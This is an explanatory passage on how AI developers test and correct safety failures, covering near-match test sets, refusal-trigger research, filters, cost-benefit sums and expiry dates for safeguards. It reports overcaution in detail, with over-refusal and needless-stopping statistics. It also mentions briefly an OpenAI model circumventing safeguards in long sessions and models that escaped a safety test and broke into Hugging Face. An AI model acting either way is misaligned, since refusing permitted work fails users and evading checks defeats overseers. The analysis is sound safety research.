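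OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and looked for causes. It found that the model remembered its instructions less well in long sessions, and trained the model to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm.

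Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The first version was "deliberately conservative", and the company has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt less.

Training the model to remember instructions was a well-chosen correction because it addressed a cause without discouraging the persistence that made the model useful.

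All this evidence comes from OpenAI, and it includes few numbers. The company did not report how often the model misbehaved before or after the changes, or how many of the interruptions were unnecessary. The replay was an imperfect comparison because the model did not always attempt the same thing again. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after access resumed, but the Hugging Face break-in that July involved models OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

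### From one failure to a set of tests

Suppose a home-repair assistant tells a user how to bypass the safety switch on a gas boiler, and carbon monoxide makes a family ill. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Reproduce the failure by running the same conversation many times on the same model version.
2. Vary it by changing the appliance, the wording, the language and the point in the conversation where the request comes.
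3. Add harmless near-matches, such as how to check that the switch works, or how to build a bypass on a model railway.
4. Choose a correction.
5. Measure harmful answers and false refusals, on test requests that played no part in the correction.
6. Release the correction to a small group first.
7. Set a date for review.

The first step matters because the original failure rate determines how many clean runs in a row are needed to test a correction. If the assistant gives the dangerous answer in 12 of 200 runs, an unchanged model has a 29 percent chance of passing 20 runs in a row. It takes about 50 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

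*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write near-matches. Its test set has 340 harmless and 240 harmful requests, and some of the harmful ones differ as little as possible from a harmless one. For example, a question about how to strangle "a tangled mess of Christmas lights" becomes one about how to strangle a person. People judged whether each model had refused.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, fully or partly | Harmful requests refused |
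|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 5.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 27.4% | 90.9% |

The model that refused harmful requests most often also refused harmless ones most often. Refusal rates varied widely by topic. Qwen2-VL answered every request for a definition, including one about the chemical composition of sarin, but refused 48 percent of questions about historical events.

In a second test, Yuan and colleagues described a harmless setting, such as a translation exercise, and followed it with 20 requests. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 70 percent of the first five requests but only 56 percent of all 20. Yuan and colleagues attribute such declines to the conversation drifting from what they had expected. Another likely reason is that after the first turn, the models received only their own last four answers and the new request. Refusing may have been reasonable once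 they no longer had the description of the setting. A developer who builds tests from long conversations should make sure the model can still see the context that made the request harmless.

### How refusals become attached to the wrong words

Near-matches are also useful as training examples. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to refuse 1,000 harmful requests, of which 300 mention a boiler, and to answer 10,000 ordinary requests, of which only 3 do. Then 99 percent of the requests that mention a boiler end in a refusal, so the model can do well in training by refusing whenever the word appears. Another 90,000 ordinary requests would add only 27 that mention a boiler, lowering the figure to 91 percent. Adding 300 harmless questions about boilers would lower it to 50 percent, and the model would have to use the rest of the request to decide whether to refuse.

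Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such harmless cues *refusal triggers*. They took harmful requests from a safety training set and had GPT-4o remove the harm while keeping everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it "legally and securely". They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, using the rule

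loss = α × loss on harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on harmless requests,

where α sets how much the refusals count. Before training, the model refused 3.6 percent of the rewritten requests. With α at 1, so that it trained only on refusals, it refused all of them. With α at 0.2, it still refused 71 percent. The rate fell to 45 percent for looser rewrites that shared fewer details with the original.

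Xue and colleagues then compared about 22,000 harmless training examples from a general collection with 248 that they had made from the refusal triggers.

| Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Before training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
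| Harmful requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples worked much better than the general ones despite being far fewer, but false refusals stayed well above their original level and the model answered more harmful requests. The increase in harmful requests answered was larger with reinforcement learning, where the model answered 25 percent of them after training on matched examples and 8 percent after training on general ones.

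A model that refuses 96 percent of school mathematics problems would be unusable, so these experiments are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its usual size. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method can miss refusals worded differently and count helpful answers that open with an apology as refusals.

Repetition in the refusals may make the problem worse. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the answers in several training sets. In one safety set, the number of different two-word sequences was 4.8 percent of the total, compared with 20.5 percent in general data. They attribute the problem to the model memorizing a few stock refusals and then using them too readily. One small Llama model refused to answer the question "How can I smash my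 exam next week?"

In one experiment, a model with one billion parameters trained without safety examples refused 63 percent of the harmless requests in the standard XSTest set, which resemble harmful ones. The rate was 84 percent when safety examples made up 40 percent of the training data and 97 percent when they made up all of it. Something other than safety examples must have caused the initial 63 percent. The experiment also did not include a set of safety examples with varied wording, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of refusals in general.

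Liu and colleagues add a term to the training loss that changes how the model's internal activity varies from one request to another. The term reduced false refusals, raising the model's score on XSTest from 51 to 86 percent, and also improved its scores on four safety tests. However, they write that the term penalizes concentrating this variation in a few directions, while their formula rewards it. Until someone resolves this contradiction, matched examples are the easier remedy to adopt.

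### Choosing a correction

A developer can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and put a filter in front of the model. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got its model Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because the company could not immediately check users' nationality.

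Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller model that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The stricter classifier therefore probably prevented little harm in this case, though it may have helped end the controls. Even before the incident, Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and had made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

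A filter has two advantages over retraining. The developer can narrow or remove the filter without changing what the model has learned, and can send blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Fable 5's blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, so a user still got an answer when the filter blocked a harmless coding question.

If the model already refuses too much, the developer can try to reduce refusals without retraining it. Yuan and colleagues used a program to find the words that had triggered each refusal, then tested three methods. They told the model to ignore those words, rephrased the request, or reduced the model's attention to the words. All three made each of the four Llama models answer more harmless requests, but also more harmful ones.

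| Llama-2-13B | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.8% | 28.5% |
| Instruction to ignore the words | 92.1% | 30.5% |
| Rephrased request | 97.5% | 32.0% |
| Reduced attention | 96.4% | 44.0% |

Rephrasing and reduced attention look almost equally good on the harmless requests, but reduced attention added more than four times as many harmful answers as rephrasing (last column).

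### Measuring both errors

A single accuracy score can hide an overcorrection. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents correctly choose between proceeding with an action and stopping. The models stopped in 28.1 percent of cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0 percent of cases where they should have stopped. An agent that always proceeded would be right 52.8 percent of the time, even though it would make every possible dangerous mistake. The test includes twice as many scenarios meant to provoke needless stopping as the opposite error, so the 28.1 percent figure does not estimate how often models stop needlessly in everyday work.

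*RefusalBench* (2026) found that three leading models refused more than half of the biology requests its designers had written as legitimate research. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of these requests and 51.9 percent of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not follow the level of risk. Across all models and requests, the refusal rate was 30 percent when counting only clear refusals and 47 percent when also counting partial and missing answers.

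Rates from near-matches need converting before they can describe normal use. Suppose near-matches make up 1 percent of the home-repair assistant's requests, and the correction has these effects:

| Harmless requests | Number per million | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-matches | 10,000 | 20% | 90% |
| All others | 990,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Total false refusals | | about 5,000 | about 15,000 |

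Testing only ordinary requests would miss most of the increase. The assistant still answers 98.5 percent of harmless requests, but a developer who tested only near-matches might think it had become useless.

The mix of questions can also change after an incident. If news of the poisoning tripled the share of questions about boilers and their safety switches, false refusals would rise to about 33,000 per million, just when people most wanted the information. The rate measured in those weeks would be higher than the long-term rate, so the developer should measure it again later.

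Harmful answers are too rare to measure this way. If the assistant gives 100 harmful answers per million requests, a random sample of 10,000 answers would contain about one. The developer has to estimate the rate from the tests built on the incident and a rough idea of how often people make such requests.

### The price of each prevented harm

Suppose that, per million requests, the correction reduces harmful answers from 100 to 20 but raises false refusals from 5,000 to 15,000. It prevents 80 harmful answers and adds 10,000 false refusals, or 125 false refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

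Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful answers do. If a false refusal wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the correction is justified only if a harmful answer does more than $125 of damage on average. If the harmful answers recommend the wrong paint and each mistake costs $20 to fix, the correction saves $1,600 and costs $10,000. If one in 100 harmful answers causes an injury valued at $1 million, the average damage is $10,000 and the correction saves $800,000.

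Even then, a narrower correction might be better. Suppose that adding near-matches to the training data produces a version with 30 harmful answers and 6,000 false refusals per million. This version prevents 70 harmful answers and adds about 14 false refusals for each one prevented. The broad version prevents only 10 more harmful answers but adds another 9,000 false refusals, or 900 for each additional harmful answer prevented. The next table shows each version's net benefit, measured in false refusals.

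| One harmful answer is as bad as | Broad correction | Narrow correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false refusals | −9,200 | −300 |
| 50 false refusals | −6,000 | +2,500 |
| 500 false refusals | +30,000 | +34,000 |
| 2,000 false refusals | +150,000 | +139,000 |

The broad correction is the best choice only when a harmful answer is more than 900 times as bad as a false refusal. When a harmful answer is 500 times as bad, the broad correction is still better than doing nothing, so a developer who had not tested a narrower version could easily choose it.

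Some false refusals do more harm than others. Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model after American tools refused to help it defend itself. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group, argues that increasingly restrictive models make it harder to respond to attacks. Cisco sells security products, but the Hugging Face case supports the point. If one in 1,000 of the extra refusals did as much damage as a harmful answer, the broad correction would cause 10 such harms while preventing 80.

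Strict safeguards could also cause misbehavior, though this is more speculative. simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, argues that making a model highly resistant to misuse can leave it "paranoid" about anything related to the forbidden subject. This is an interpretation of one incident. Testing it would require comparing models with and without the safeguard.

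### Keeping a correction or letting it expire

The case for keeping a strict correction is strongest when the harm is rare and severe. A period without incidents after the correction is weak evidence that it is unnecessary, because the correction may have prevented them. Even without the correction, a harm that happens once every two years on average has a 78 percent chance of not happening in any given six months. Wrongly loosening the correction may also have irreversible consequences, whereas a user who gets a false refusal can often find help elsewhere.

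Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. The company expected many false positives but thought misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

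One reason to give corrections an expiry date is that people notice harms but mostly overlook false refusals. An employee risks more blame for the next incident by proposing to loosen a safeguard than by leaving it in place. Corrections can also accumulate. If each of 20 incidents led to a correction that added 1,000 false refusals per million requests, the model would wrongly refuse an extra 2 percent of requests. With an expiry date, someone has to justify each correction again with current evidence.

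Anthropic's later changes suggest that review can remove many false refusals. In August 2026, two months after the launch, the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85 percent fewer requests to a weaker model. It still blocks subjects such as virology and toxicology, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users of the next version could also see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions. Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the new biology classifier misses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop in diverted requests came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

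In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI could relax most of its emergency restrictions on ChatGPT because it had new tools, Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports. He said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health. According to Sherwood News, he acknowledged that this had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. Senator Josh Hawley questioned whether the chatbot had been restrictive at all and accused it of encouraging children to harm themselves. Publishing the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals before and after the restrictions would have let both sides check these claims.

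A review also depends on users noticing when a safeguard has acted, because otherwise they can't report false positives. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized in June for a safeguard in Fable 5 that limited help with developing advanced AI models, and decided to make it visible.

Neither OpenAI's account of its long-running model nor Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 gives a date for reviewing the safeguards. Some emergency measures end without a review date because they are so costly. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for only that long after the Hugging Face incident. A filter or an instruction can run unnoticed for years, but a developer can give it an end date. A trained refusal can't expire on a set date because it is part of the model's parameters. Instead, the developer can leave the examples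 that taught the refusal out of the next model's training unless someone renews them.

Whether a correction expires by default should depend on the severity of the harm it addresses. For mild harms, it could lapse after, say, 90 days unless the tests still show a need for it. For potentially catastrophic harms, it should stay until there is good evidence for loosening it, but developers should still review it on a fixed date. Anthropic has proposed four criteria for judging the severity of a method that bypasses safeguards: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others can obtain it. Developers could use similar criteria to choose the default.

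To review the correction without exposing anyone to the old failure, the developer can run a copy of the current model without the correction offline on the incident tests, the near-matches and a recent sample of ordinary requests. If the home-repair assistant's newer model no longer explains how to bypass the safety switch, even without the correction, the developer can drop the correction and keep the tests.
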